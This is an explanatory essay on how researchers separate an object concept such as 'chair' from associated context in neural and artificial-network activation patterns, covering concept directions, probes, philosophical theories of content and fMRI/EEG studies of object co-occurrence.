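# Isolating an object concept in neural activation patterns: separating what is perceived from what is associated

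## What an activation pattern for a chair contains

An activation pattern is the list of activity values of many units in response to one input. The units can be neurons, small blocks of brain tissue in a scan, or coordinates inside an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists use these patterns to work out what a brain represents, and researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI models, do the same for networks. Both groups face the problem that the pattern for an object also contains much information about other things.

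When a network trained on photographs is shown a picture of a chair, units that respond to chairs become active, but so do units that normally respond to tables, dining rooms and people sitting down. If a researcher labels the whole pattern "chair", the label also covers the units for tables and dining rooms. A table is an associated feature of a chair, meaning that it often accompanies a chair but is not part of what makes it one. A seat is a constitutive feature, one that belongs to the concept itself. Isolating the concept means finding the part of the pattern that corresponds to the constitutive features. Some features, such as sitting, are hard to assign to either group.

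### How researchers record a pattern

Researchers usually measure activation patterns in people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, which changes the local magnetic field, and the scanner records that change in each voxel, a small box of tissue. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* reports that the best machines in 2004 divided the brain into about 150,000 voxels, each about the size of a grain of rice. The activation pattern consists of one number for each voxel.

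Each voxel pools the responses of a great many neurons. The simulation in *Understanding multivariate brain activity* models a voxel's response as a weighted sum, $h_i = \sum_k w_{ki}\, g_k$, over the responses $g_k$ of 180 model neurons. A voxel that responds to both chairs and tables may therefore contain some neurons that respond to chairs and others that respond to tables, with no single neuron responding to both. Older analyses tested voxels one at a time. Multivoxel pattern analysis, which Mahmoudi, Takerkart and colleagues (2012) review in *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, uses the joint pattern, so it can detect information spread thinly across many voxels.

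A researcher can copy an artificial network's activity values exactly, without a scanner, because the computer already holds them as numbers. The difficulty is choosing which list of numbers to study. A network works in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. Gemma-3-27B is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. It turns an image into 256 pieces, or tokens, and passes them through 62 layers, as Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Did I See It or Think It?* Each token has one list of numbers at each layer, so a single photograph produces nearly 16,000 lists. "The" activation pattern for a chair therefore means the pattern at some layer and some position, and a concept that is easy to find at one layer may be hard to find at another.

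Researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for something in the world, which causes confusion. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* uses a distinction from philosophy to separate the two. The vehicle is the internal activity that does the representing, and the content is what that activity represents. Activity that represents a table is a vehicle, and it can occur with no table nearby.

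### Why no single unit is the chair unit

Brains and neural networks mostly represent a concept such as "chair" through activity across many units, so isolating it usually takes more than finding and reading a single unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this arrangement, called distributed coding, back to work by Hinton and colleagues in 1986. Distributed coding increases capacity, because combinations of a thousand units can represent vastly more than the thousand concepts possible with one per unit. It also helps with learning, because the units that armchairs and stools share let experience with one carry over to the other.

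The drawback is that each unit takes part in several concepts, which interpretability researchers call being polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has units, so the features must share them. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic units can also arise for other reasons. Either way, a unit that becomes active for a chair is weak evidence for any particular concept, because it may respond mainly to tables or staircases.

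### Directions, scores and probes

Since single units are unreliable, researchers look for combinations. A list of $d$ activity values is a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, and a concept direction is a vector in that space which they take to stand for a concept. In the simplest picture the whole pattern is a sum of such directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

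$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $h(x)$ is the pattern for input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ is how strongly that concept is present.

A made-up network with four units and three concepts shows how this works. Each number gives a unit's activity relative to its average, so a negative number means the unit is less active than usual.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
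|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Table direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Room direction | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pattern: 4 × chair + 2 × table + 2 × room | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Unit 1 is the most active, but only half of its activity comes from the chair. The chair raises unit 4 by 2, but the table and the room together lower it by the same amount, so the unit looks unrelated to chairs.

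The concept score recovers the strength of a single concept from the summed pattern. It is the dot product of the pattern with the concept's direction, calculated by multiplying the two lists unit by unit and adding the results. For the chair, this gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, which is the strength used to build the pattern. The table and room scores are both 2, which also match the strengths used.

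The scores are this clean because the three directions are at right angles to one another. In a network with more concepts than units, the concept directions cannot all be at right angles. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, therefore distinguish the direction along which a network writes a concept into the pattern from the direction that best reads it out. They model the pattern as $x = \alpha s + \beta d$, where $s$ is the concept's own direction and $d$ is an unrelated distractor. A reading direction $w$ recovers the strength $\alpha$ exactly if $w \cdot s = 1$ and $w \cdot d = 0$, so a good reading direction for the chair must give zero for whatever else is in the pattern.

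A reader fails this test if its direction mixes in some of the table direction. For example, (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) is 0.8 times the chair direction above plus 0.6 times the table direction. A photograph of a table at strength 4, with no chair, has the pattern (2, 2, −2, −2). The true chair direction gives this pattern a score of 0, while the mixed direction gives it 2.4.

Researchers often find a reading direction by training a probe, which can produce this sort of lean. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, here "chair" and "no chair". It usually computes a score $w \cdot h$, subtracts a threshold $b$ and converts the result into a probability, $\sigma(w \cdot h - b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With the true chair direction as $w$ and a threshold of 3, the pattern in the table gives a 73% probability of a chair, and the photograph of a lone table gives 5%.

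But training rewards whatever separates the two sets of examples. Suppose every chair photograph in the training set also has a table in it, both at strength 4, and the other photographs have neither. The true direction scores 4 on the chair photographs and 0 on the rest. The leaning direction scores 5.6 and 0, and this wider gap makes it look like the better chair detector on the training data. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally, noting that a classifier may separate two classes well even if no single consistent direction takes an input from one class to the other.

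All of this assumes that concepts are directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of this assumption, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is probably false, since days of the week, for example, seem to lie on a circle. Lee and colleagues also argue that any claim that a feature is a direction must specify the model, the place in that model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The weak version may well be enough for a chair, but this needs to be checked.

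### Why learning puts the table in the pattern

A chair can activate patterns related to tables because the association helps predict whether a table is present. Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs has 200 with a chair, 250 with a table and 140 with both. The probability that a random photograph contains a table is 25%. If the photograph contains a chair, the probability rises to 140 out of 200, or 70%.

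A system that has to predict what else is in the picture does better if it uses this. The standard penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. On the chair photographs, the penalty averages 1.52 bits for a system that always gives a table a 25% probability, and 0.88 bits for one that raises the probability to 70%. Training pushes the network toward the smaller penalty, which it can reach only if a chair in the picture changes its activations in a way that raises the output for "table". That change is the table-related activity the researcher later finds in the pattern, and it is all that saying the network "expects" a table means.

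Researchers often measure the association between two objects by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of how often they appear in the same picture to how often they would by chance. In this collection, the two objects would share 50 photographs by chance but actually share 140, a ratio of 2.8, or about 1.5 bits. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) uses this measure to choose an object for each test image that would fit the scene but is not in it.

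The association between an object and a type of scene need not be equally strong in both directions. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) distinguish the share of scenes of a given type that contain an object, P(object|scene), from the share of the object's pictures that come from that type of scene, P(scene|object). Nearly every dining room has a chair, but many chairs are in offices, so one would expect a dining room to evoke a chair more strongly than a chair evokes a dining room.

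Vision models can learn to associate objects without explicit prediction. Many are trained without labels, by adjusting the network until two random crops of one photograph give similar activations. The crops are meant to show parts of the same object. But Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, point out that one crop may show a chair and the other a glass on the table beside it, and training then makes the activations for chairs and glasses more similar.

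Compression has a similar effect. Prieto and colleagues argue that when a network has to fit many concepts into few units, some overlap between directions helps if the concepts tend to occur together. In their example, the presence of the word "December" in a text helps to reconstruct the word "Christmas". If the directions for chair and table overlapped, the pattern for a chair would likewise include a weak table component, and most of the time a table would be present.

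Brains face the same regularities, and people learn which objects to expect together in which settings. *Predictive Feedback and Conscious Visual Experience* (Panichello, Cheung and Bar, 2013) describes how a few cues can activate a whole set of these expectations, which psychologists call a context frame. A cubicle, for example, brings to mind a copy machine but not an octopus. A good learner's pattern for a chair should therefore include the table, which is a problem only for someone trying to isolate the chair.

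### A table in the photograph, or a table from the chair

The pattern (4, 2, 2, 0) had a table score of 2. That score could have come about in two quite different ways.

One reason the pattern contains more than the chair is that other objects appear in the same input. An image of a chair may also show the corner of a table, with a blurred stretch of dining room behind it. The table is present, if only faintly, so the network is correct to register it, and the researcher is mistaken to label the entire pattern "chair".

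The chair can also evoke activity for a table and a room when the photograph shows only a chair on a white background. Activity for something absent from the input is called evoked activation. A word in the prompt can also cause it, as can imagination in people.

The four numbers are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from this pattern alone which one occurred. In an ordinary photograph of a dining room, both probably happen at once, with the table activation coming partly from the visible table and partly from its association with the chair.

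Experimenters can at least remove the surroundings. Bonner and Epstein (2021, *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics*) showed people single objects on meaningless textured backgrounds, so any response related to an object's usual context had to come from the object itself. Vilas and colleagues give a VLM the same object twice, once in its full scene and once on plain grey.

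The remedies also differ. If the table is in the photograph, a researcher can crop it out or compare the picture with one that has the same table and no chair. If the chair evokes the table, cropping won't remove the table activity, and neither will averaging over a thousand chairs, because the activity occurs with every chair. Distinguishing an evoked table from one in the picture takes other evidence, such as how strong the activity is or which part of the image it comes from.

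### What a clean separation would be good for

The most direct use is to find out whether a model detected an object or only inferred it from context. VLMs sometimes describe objects that are not in the image, often ones that would fit the scene. If a model mentions a chair in a photograph of a dining table, a chair score could show whether anything in the image supports the claim, but only if the score does not also rise for dining tables. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues relate this to reality monitoring, psychologists' term for the ability to tell what one perceived from what one's own mind supplied. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) applies the same question to parts of objects, testing whether a model reports an essential part as visible when the pictured object lacks it.

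A clean chair direction should also work in unusual places. A detector that relies partly on tables will do well on furniture catalogues but badly on a chair left on a beach. Researchers also add concept directions to a network's activations to change its output, and a chair direction that partly encodes tables would push the output toward tables as well.

In brain research, separating what is perceived from what is associated mostly helps with interpreting results. A region that responds reliably to chairs may represent chairs or the kind of room where people usually find them, and researchers cannot tell which from a scan of someone looking at a chair in a dining room.

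## Deciding which features belong to the concept

Like the table, the chair's own parts can enter the pattern either because they are perceived or because they are associated with what is perceived. The seat is usually visible, but from some angles one leg hides another, and a network trained on thousands of chairs may still show activity for the hidden leg. Whether a feature is visible is therefore a separate question from whether it belongs to the concept, and the two questions together give four cases.

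| | Visible in the photograph | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Constitutive feature** | The seat | The fourth leg, hidden behind another |
| **Associated feature** | A table beside the chair | A table that usually goes with chairs but is absent here |

Whether a feature is in the photograph is easily confused with whether it belongs to the concept, because the seat meets both conditions and the absent table meets neither. A researcher who selects features by whether they are in the photograph would wrongly exclude the hidden leg and include the visible table.

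Which features to keep depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a VLM detected a chair or guessed it from the dining room wants only the features for the visible seat, since activity for a hidden leg also reflects a guess. But if the goal is to add "chair" to a network's activations, the features should cover the seat and all four legs, visible or not.

Researchers have to decide which features belong to the concept before they choose a method, because methods differ in which of the four cases they remove. Cropping the photograph, or comparing it with one of the same room without the chair, removes the visible table but leaves all evoked activation, including that for the hidden leg. Filtering out all evoked activation removes the hidden leg and keeps the visible table.

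The network's own learning may not separate the leg from the table either. Yudkowsky's *Neural Categories* (2008) describes a toy network for sorting invented objects. The objects are usually either blue, egg-shaped, furry, luminous and full of vanadium, or red, cubic, smooth, dark and full of palladium. Each property has a node, and the connection between two nodes strengthens when they are often active together. When the network is given a furry, egg-shaped object that is an unusual reddish purple, its nodes for "glows" and "contains vanadium" become highly active, though nobody has yet tested the object for either property.

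If the same network learned chairs, a visible seat would activate the features for both a hidden leg and an absent table. If 90% of the chairs have a fourth leg and 70% have a table nearby, the connections reflect that difference in frequency, but not which of the two is part of a chair. A large vision network could also learn that legs stay in a fixed position relative to the seat while tables do not. That would help, but someone still has to decide that a fixed position matters in determining what belongs to the chair.

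### Why no definition settles the boundary

A dictionary definition of "chair" gives little help in deciding which features belong to the concept. Even legs, which seem essential, are missing from an office chair that stands on a single post with wheels. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that people use the same name for kitchen chairs and office chairs despite their obvious differences.

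Psychologists have found that membership in a category comes in degrees, which they call typicality. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* (Folstein and Dieciuc, 2019) reviews work on this going back to Eleanor Rosch. People rate some members of a category as better examples than others, and they classify the better examples faster and more consistently. On Rosch's account, a typical member shares many features with other members of its category and few with contrasting categories. If so, features are probably constitutive to different degrees too, with a chair's seat near the top and its armrests somewhere in the middle.

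Typicality also depends on context. A robin is usually a better example of a bird than a penguin is, but not in a scene from Antarctica. A piano resembles other furniture when someone has to lift it and other instruments when someone plays it. Any ranking of features that people give therefore depends partly on the context they had in mind.

Researchers disagree about whether a concept has a core that is the same every time. One view is that it does, and that context only affects what people do with that core. The controlled semantic cognition framework, which Folstein and Dieciuc examine, places the core in a "hub" in the anterior temporal lobe. The hub links the brain regions that handle sight, sound, touch and movement, while a separate control network selects what the current task needs.

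The evidence for a hub comes largely from people with brain damage. Patients with semantic dementia, which affects this region, categorise typical objects more accurately than atypical ones, and they make mistakes such as classing butterflies as birds. Temporarily suppressing the region with magnetic stimulation slows the naming of atypical objects but not typical ones.

On the rival view, people assemble a concept each time from the features the situation calls for. *Flexible Conceptual Representations* (Truman and Kutas, 2024) cites an experiment in which Barsalou asked people to define the same words twice, two weeks apart. Their two sets of definitions overlapped by only about 66%. In another experiment, reading "emerald" sped up responses to "cucumber", which is the same colour, but only when participants had first done a task that drew their attention to colour. The same clip of an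 animal also produced different fMRI patterns depending on whether people attended to the type of animal or to its behaviour.

Truman and Kutas admit that this flexibility creates a problem, because if everyone builds every concept anew, it is hard to explain how two people ever understand each other. They suggest asking how strongly, and with what probability, each feature activates, rather than whether a core always does. Prominent features start with an advantage, which the context then raises or lowers.

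This seems the better question for someone who measures activations, because strength and frequency are measurable. The 66% figure doesn't rule out a core, since the shared two thirds could contain one, and people may not write down everything that was active. But even a proven core would not let the researcher separate the concept from its associations, because a chair may evoke a table so reliably that the table activity is as stable as the seat activity.

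### Sitting, beanbags and toy chairs

A person sitting in the chair is a separate part of the scene, and so an associated feature, but the affordance of sitting is a property of the chair, whose size and shape allow someone to sit on it. Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, report that psychologists' main candidate for the core of concepts such as chair and pencil was the object's function. On that view, the affordance is constitutive of the concept, perhaps more so than the legs.

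But defining chairs by function alone would wrongly include beds, steps and low walls, which people can sit on, and exclude a broken chair roped off in a museum, which nobody can. The psychologist Hampton describes one way to fix this, which is to go by the function the designer intended. That would include the museum chair, but Hampton adds that people also consider physical appearance.

Whether a beanbag or a doll's-house chair counts as a chair depends on which features define the concept. If the features are based on use, the beanbag counts because it is for sitting on, while the toy does not because it would not hold a person. If they are based on shape, the toy counts because it has legs and a fixed back, which the beanbag lacks.

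Probably no fact about chairs decides between these lists. A researcher can leave both objects out when estimating the concept direction, then score them to see what the direction picked up. If ordinary chairs score 4 and beanbags score 1, the direction probably follows shape more than use. The toy is less informative because a photograph of it with nothing nearby to show the scale may look just like one of a real chair. Images of chairs with an essential part removed and the names people give to borderline objects provide further checks.

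### When a table activates the "chair" state

Even with an agreed list of features, a researcher who finds a state that becomes active for chairs still has to show that it represents chairs. Philosophers have long discussed the same problem for thoughts. Causal theories of content start from the idea that a state is about whatever causes it, which makes it hard to explain how a state could misrepresent its cause.

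In the numerical example, the direction that mixed chair and table, (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), gives a score of 3.2 to a lone chair and 2.4 to a lone table, both at strength 4. Suppose the "chair" state counts as active whenever this score is above 2, every chair and table in the 1,000 photographs has strength 4, and nothing else affects the score. The state is then active for all 310 photographs that contain a chair, a table or both. If it means "chair", it is wrong about the 110 photographs with a table and no chair. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "chair or table" and cannot be wrong.

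The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for a list joined by "or". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to neural networks and argues that correlation alone cannot determine what an internal state represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. If the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, responded in exactly the same way to face-like electrical outlets, it would represent "faces or face-like objects", judged only by the information it carries. Its response to an outlet would be an error only relative to a task, such as recognising other people.

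Some replies hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Landau and Keren discuss Nicholas Shea's version, in which a state can acquire its function through learning, so the theory could apply to trained networks. But this version may not exclude tables from what a "chair" state represents. If training strengthened the state partly because it helped to predict tables, responding to tables could be part of its function.

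Fodor's own reply was that some causes depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives three conditions, which for the chair come to this:

1. It is a law that chairs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state, such as a table, does so only because chairs do, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence holds at the present moment and is not just a matter of history.

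Under asymmetric dependence, a neural state that responds to both chairs and tables means "chair" if losing its response to chairs would also end its response to tables, but not the reverse. Its response to a table is then a mistake.

The condition about history rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean food. A table's effect on the "chair" state may be like the bell's, which would be a problem for Fodor. The network learned the link because chairs and tables appeared together, but the link may no longer depend on chairs.

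That is close to the main objection, that nothing physical seems to make the table's link depend on the chair's. The state is only a set of activity values, and many things could produce those values independently. Saying that tables remind the network of chairs, and so activate the state that means "chair", doesn't answer the objection because it assumes the meaning that the theory has to explain. Hilary Putnam makes a similar complaint in *A Theory of Reference*. He argues that when we imagine cats not causing people to say "cat", we naturally imagine that the word means something else, which already takes meaning for granted.

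*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* objects that the link that supposedly fixes the meaning generally depends on some mechanism the other links do not share. Removing that mechanism would break this link and leave the others working.

In an artificial network, researchers can test whether tables activate the "chair" state through the same components as chairs. They would look for the components through which seats and backs activate the state, disable them, and then show the network chairs alone and tables alone. If tables use the same components, perhaps because a tabletop looks like a large seat, both responses should disappear. If tables use separate components, they should still activate the state after chairs no longer do. Researchers can also run the reverse test by disabling the components specific to tables, which should leave the response to chairs intact.

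A separate route for tables would count against asymmetric dependence, but it would make the concept easier to isolate, because a researcher could remove it without damaging the response to chairs. Shared components would be harder to deal with, because the network would be failing to distinguish the two objects where they look alike.

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) used a related design with made-up categories. It removed one property, such as layout, from a network's internal representation. The network should then have been unable to tell a "blick" from a "slup", which differ in layout, but still able to tell a "blick" from a "dax", which differ in shape. To pass, a network had to perform at chance on the removed property (33% for layout) and score above 75% on the others. The networks did not pass, so finding and labeling a concept inside a network does not guarantee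 that the network's output depends on it in the expected way.

Such an experiment also has to test the whole path from picture to state, because testing each link separately can mislead. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. Yet the hiker's survival does not depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, a table might affect some component, and that component might affect the "chair" state, without the table making any difference to the state.

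A simpler test requires only counting how often each kind of object activates the state. Robert Rupert proposed that a state refers to the kind of thing that causes it most efficiently, meaning in the largest share of encounters. With the threshold at 3 instead of 2, the state in the example is active for all 200 photographs with a chair (100%) and for 140 of the 250 with a table (56%), so by this test it refers to chairs. With the threshold at 2, both rates are 100% and the test gives no answer. Rupert meant the theory only for natural kinds such as dogs, so for furniture it is at best a rule of thumb.

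### Writing down the target

Choosing the comparison objects takes as much care as choosing the chairs. In *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, Cash imagines someone who learns "kangaroo" from many kangaroos, with only walruses as a contrast. This person may have learned something closer to "animal that hops on its back legs", which also fits a wallaby. Similarly, a probe trained to distinguish chairs from bicycles could end up detecting furniture.

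Before recording any activations, a researcher should write down which features to keep, whether they have to be visible, what the concept must be distinguished from and which responses count as errors. For the chair, the note might read: "A chair is a raised seat with a back, made for one person, including parts hidden from view. It must be distinguished from tables, stools, sofas and empty dining rooms. A response to a table without a chair is an error. Beanbags and toy chairs are undecided, and stay out of the data until the direction is fixed." Someone who wants to know whether a VLM really detected the chair would change "including parts hidden from view" to "visible parts only", and would then have to remove the hidden leg as well.

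## Measuring how much of a pattern comes from associations

Once a researcher has decided that a table is not part of a chair, they can measure how much table-related activity a chair produces. The basic experiment is to show the chair alone, with no table or room in the input, and test whether the activations still carry information about the objects and settings that usually appear with it.

This test is easy in the four-unit network because the table direction is known. Suppose a lone chair at strength 4 also evokes a table at strength 1. The pattern is then (2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 1.5), and its table score is 1.

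Nobody knows the table direction in a brain, so neuroscientists usually compare whole patterns. If a lone table likewise evokes a chair at strength 1, its pattern is (2.5, 2.5, −1.5, −1.5). The cosine similarity of the two patterns, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is 0.47. Without the evoked parts, it would be 0. So if associations contribute to the patterns, objects that tend to appear with the same things should produce similar patterns.

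Chairs and tables would produce similar patterns even if neither evoked the other, because both have legs and are often made of wood. Much of the disagreement over the brain results is about whether the similarity comes from association or from shared features like these.

### Predicting a response from an object's company

Bonner and Epstein, whose experiment used single objects on textured backgrounds, first measured which objects usually appear together. They took 22,210 photographs of scenes in which people had labelled every object, and reduced each photograph to a list of its objects. They then adapted word2vec, an algorithm that learns about words by predicting a missing word from the words around it. Their version, object2vec, predicts a missing object from the other objects in the photograph. It gives each object a list of eight numbers, and objects that appear in similar scenes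 get similar lists.

Four people in an fMRI scanner then viewed 810 images, ten from each of 81 categories. They had to press a button whenever an object looked warped, which required them to attend to the object but not to think about where it belongs.

For each voxel, the researchers fitted a linear model of the form

$$\hat{y}(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} \beta_k\, z_k(c),$$

where $z_k(c)$ is the $k$-th object2vec number for category $c$, $\beta_k$ is a weight fitted to that voxel, and $\hat{y}(c)$ is the predicted response. The procedure had four steps:

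1. Divide the 81 categories into nine groups of nine.
2. Fit the weights on eight of the groups, with 20 extra variables from an image-recognition network to absorb the effects of simple visual features.
3. Use only the object2vec numbers and their weights to predict the responses to the nine categories left out, and repeat until every group has been left out once.
4. Correlate the 81 predictions with the 81 measured responses, and compare the result with what 5,000 random shufflings of the category labels give.

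A made-up example with two numbers per object instead of eight shows what a successful prediction means. The numbers stand for "dining room" and "street" (the real ones have no such clear labels). A table has (0.9, 0), a plate (0.8, 0) and a car (0, 0.9), and a voxel's responses to them are 1.8, 1.6 and 0. The fitted weights are 2 and 0. For a chair with (0.7, 0.1), the model predicts 1.4, although no chair was used in the fit. If the measured response is close to 1.4, the model has predicted the voxel's response to a chair from what chairs usually appear with.

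The predictions worked best in the parahippocampal place area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds more to scenes than to single objects. They worked especially well in its front part and the adjoining parahippocampal cortex. In neighbouring regions that respond mainly to objects, ordinary word2vec, which is trained on text, predicted better. This may be because word statistics carry more information about what kind of thing an object is, or because objects of one kind tend to have similar shapes.

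The patterns might instead reflect how large objects are and whether they stay fixed in place. Objects that appear together often have similar sizes, and earlier work had linked the parahippocampal place area to both size and stability. Bonner and Epstein therefore collected ratings of both properties and fitted a second model to them. This model did better than object2vec in most of the place area. Object2vec did better only in the front part and the cortex beyond it, so the case for associations is strongest there.

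Epstein had found no sign of such a relation in the place area in a 2011 experiment with MacEvoy, which used only eight categories. The later experiment was much more sensitive, but four people is still a small group, even with several scanning sessions each. Chairs and tables also share more than size and stability. People use both at meals, for instance, so a voxel that responds to things used at meals would pass the test without any activity for an absent table.

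### Separating context from meaning

Researchers can test that alternative by measuring what objects mean separately from where they occur. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people to judge 190 objects, three at a time. Some people chose the two objects that looked most alike, some chose the two most alike in use and function, and others chose the two they would most likely find together. Given a parrot, a chick and a tractor, the right answer for people judging which objects occur together was the chick and the tractor, because both belong on a farm. Half of the groups saw photographs, and half saw only the objects' names.

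The researchers used each group's choices to compute a dissimilarity for every pair of objects, from 0 for a pair that raters always chose together to 1 for a pair they never chose together. This gave six models, one from pictures and one from words for each of appearance, concept and context.

They compared these models with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp many times a second. For each moment after a picture appeared, they trained a classifier to use the voltages to distinguish each pair of objects. The better the classifier did, the more dissimilar they considered the two brain responses. One dataset had usable recordings from 46 people who saw ten pictures a second. The other had recordings from 19 people who saw about three a second, with each picture repeated three times. Everyone watched for a colour change at the centre of the screen, so the objects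 didn't matter to the task.

In both datasets, appearance began to make its own contribution at about 110 milliseconds, and concept at 160 to 185 milliseconds. The table shows when context began to predict the responses in the slower dataset, depending on what the researchers controlled for.

| Controlled for | Context judged from pictures | Context judged from words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 ms | 184 ms |
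| Appearance | 140 ms | 196 ms |
| Concept | 384 ms | No evidence |
| Appearance and concept | 384 ms | No evidence |

In the faster dataset, context made no detectable contribution once appearance and concept were both controlled.

The control is a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing what a third predicts of each. If $r_{BX}$ is the correlation of the brain data with context, $r_{BC}$ their correlation with concept and $r_{XC}$ the correlation between context and concept, then

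$$r_{BX\cdot C} = \frac{r_{BX} - r_{BC}\, r_{XC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{BC}^2)(1 - r_{XC}^2)}}.$$

In a made-up example, context correlates with the brain data at 0.10, concept correlates with the brain data at 0.14, and context and concept correlate with each other at 0.7. The partial correlation between context and the brain data, controlling for concept, is then about 0.003. Context predicts the brain data on its own, but almost all of that correlation is expected from its overlap with concept.

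These photographs showed objects in natural scenes, so the context was often visible. That should have made an effect of context easier to find, but it also means that the late effect at 384 milliseconds might come from the background and not from anything the object evoked. However, even in the slower stream the next picture appeared after 300 milliseconds, which may not leave much time for associations to develop. Kim and colleagues suggest that objects found together share many conceptual features, as a toothbrush and toothpaste do, and that the brain may represent context most strongly when two related objects are present at once.

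An fMRI experiment with words points to the same overlap. Martin, Douglas and colleagues (2018), in *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features*, asked 1,600 people to list the conceptual features of objects. The lists for both "comb" and "hairdryer" included "used to style hair" and "found in salons". The similarity between activity patterns in parahippocampal cortex tracked the conceptual similarity computed from these lists. Bonner and Epstein found their strongest effect of co-occurrence in the same area, so researchers could classify the same activity as conceptual or contextual depending on the model they use.

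Whether a feature such as "found in salons" belongs to the context or the concept depends on the definition used. If a researcher counts "found in dining rooms" as part of what a chair is, controlling for the concept necessarily removes the association with dining rooms. Kim and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem by asking about use rather than location, but the two are hard to separate for a fork and a plate.

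### Variance that belongs to neither explanation

Variance partitioning is a way to measure this overlap. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in a response that a model accounts for. The researcher fits one model with the context features ($A$), one with the conceptual features ($B$) and one with both. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* gives the formulas for any two sets of features:

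$$R^2_{\text{unique}}(A) = R^2_{A,B} - R^2_B, \qquad R^2_{\text{shared}}(A,B) = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{A,B}.$$

Suppose context alone accounts for 20% of a voxel's variation across objects, concept alone for 25%, and both together for 27%. Context then has a unique share of 2% and concept 7%, and the remaining 18% is shared.

The data offer no basis for dividing the 18% between context and concept, or for assigning it all to concept because concept predicts better overall. In the extreme case, each object has the same value $a$ for context and concept. A voxel whose response is $2a$ could then be responding to context with a weight of 2, to concept with a weight of 2, or to both with a weight of 1 each. These possibilities predict the same response to every object in the experiment, so more scans of the same objects would not help distinguish them. That would require objects whose context and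 concept values differ.

In the example, the activity that really depends on context could account for anywhere from 2% to 20% of the variation. A partial correlation measures only what remains after removing the overlap. Kim and colleagues' result therefore shows that, with these objects, concept predicts nearly everything that context predicts, not that the brain ignores context.

This problem had already arisen in research on scene-responsive regions, with quite different models. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, recorded responses to 1,386 photographs of natural scenes. One of their models described simple patterns of light and dark, another the distance to the main objects, and a third the kinds of object present. All three predicted responses well, but they mostly predicted the same variation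 in those responses. The researchers concluded that they had no good basis for preferring any of the three.

The method can sometimes favor one model over another. *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model* compares a model of oriented edges with a model of the layout of surfaces in depth, also in scene-responsive regions. In the parahippocampal place area, the edge model's unique share was larger than the shared part, and the layout model had no significant unique share. Researchers therefore have to rule out a simple visual explanation before concluding that such a region holds knowledge about dining rooms.

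### Animals and the places they live

One way to reduce the overlap is to pair things that occur together but have little else in common. A polar bear and an ice landscape share much less than a comb and a hairdryer do. In *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023) used six animals, shown on neutral backgrounds, and the six settings that go with them, such as jungle for gorillas and seashores for seagulls. They compared two predictions about the brain patterns. If the brain separates animals from scenes, the pattern for a gorilla should resemble the pattern for a polar bear more than the pattern for a jungle. If co-occurrence shapes the patterns, the gorilla pattern should be closer to the jungle pattern than to the patterns for other scenes. Across the stimuli, these predictions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so they shared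 very little variance.

In 19 people, the patterns in high-level visual cortex mostly followed the division between animals and scenes. Co-occurrence had no significant effect there, including in the parahippocampal place area. It had a small effect in parietal and frontal regions that support goal-directed behaviour.

But the participants were judging how likely each picture was to occur with the previous one, so the effect in parietal and frontal regions may reflect that judgement and might disappear if they only looked at the pictures. The maps for co-occurrence and for the animal-scene division also did not differ significantly when compared directly across the whole brain.

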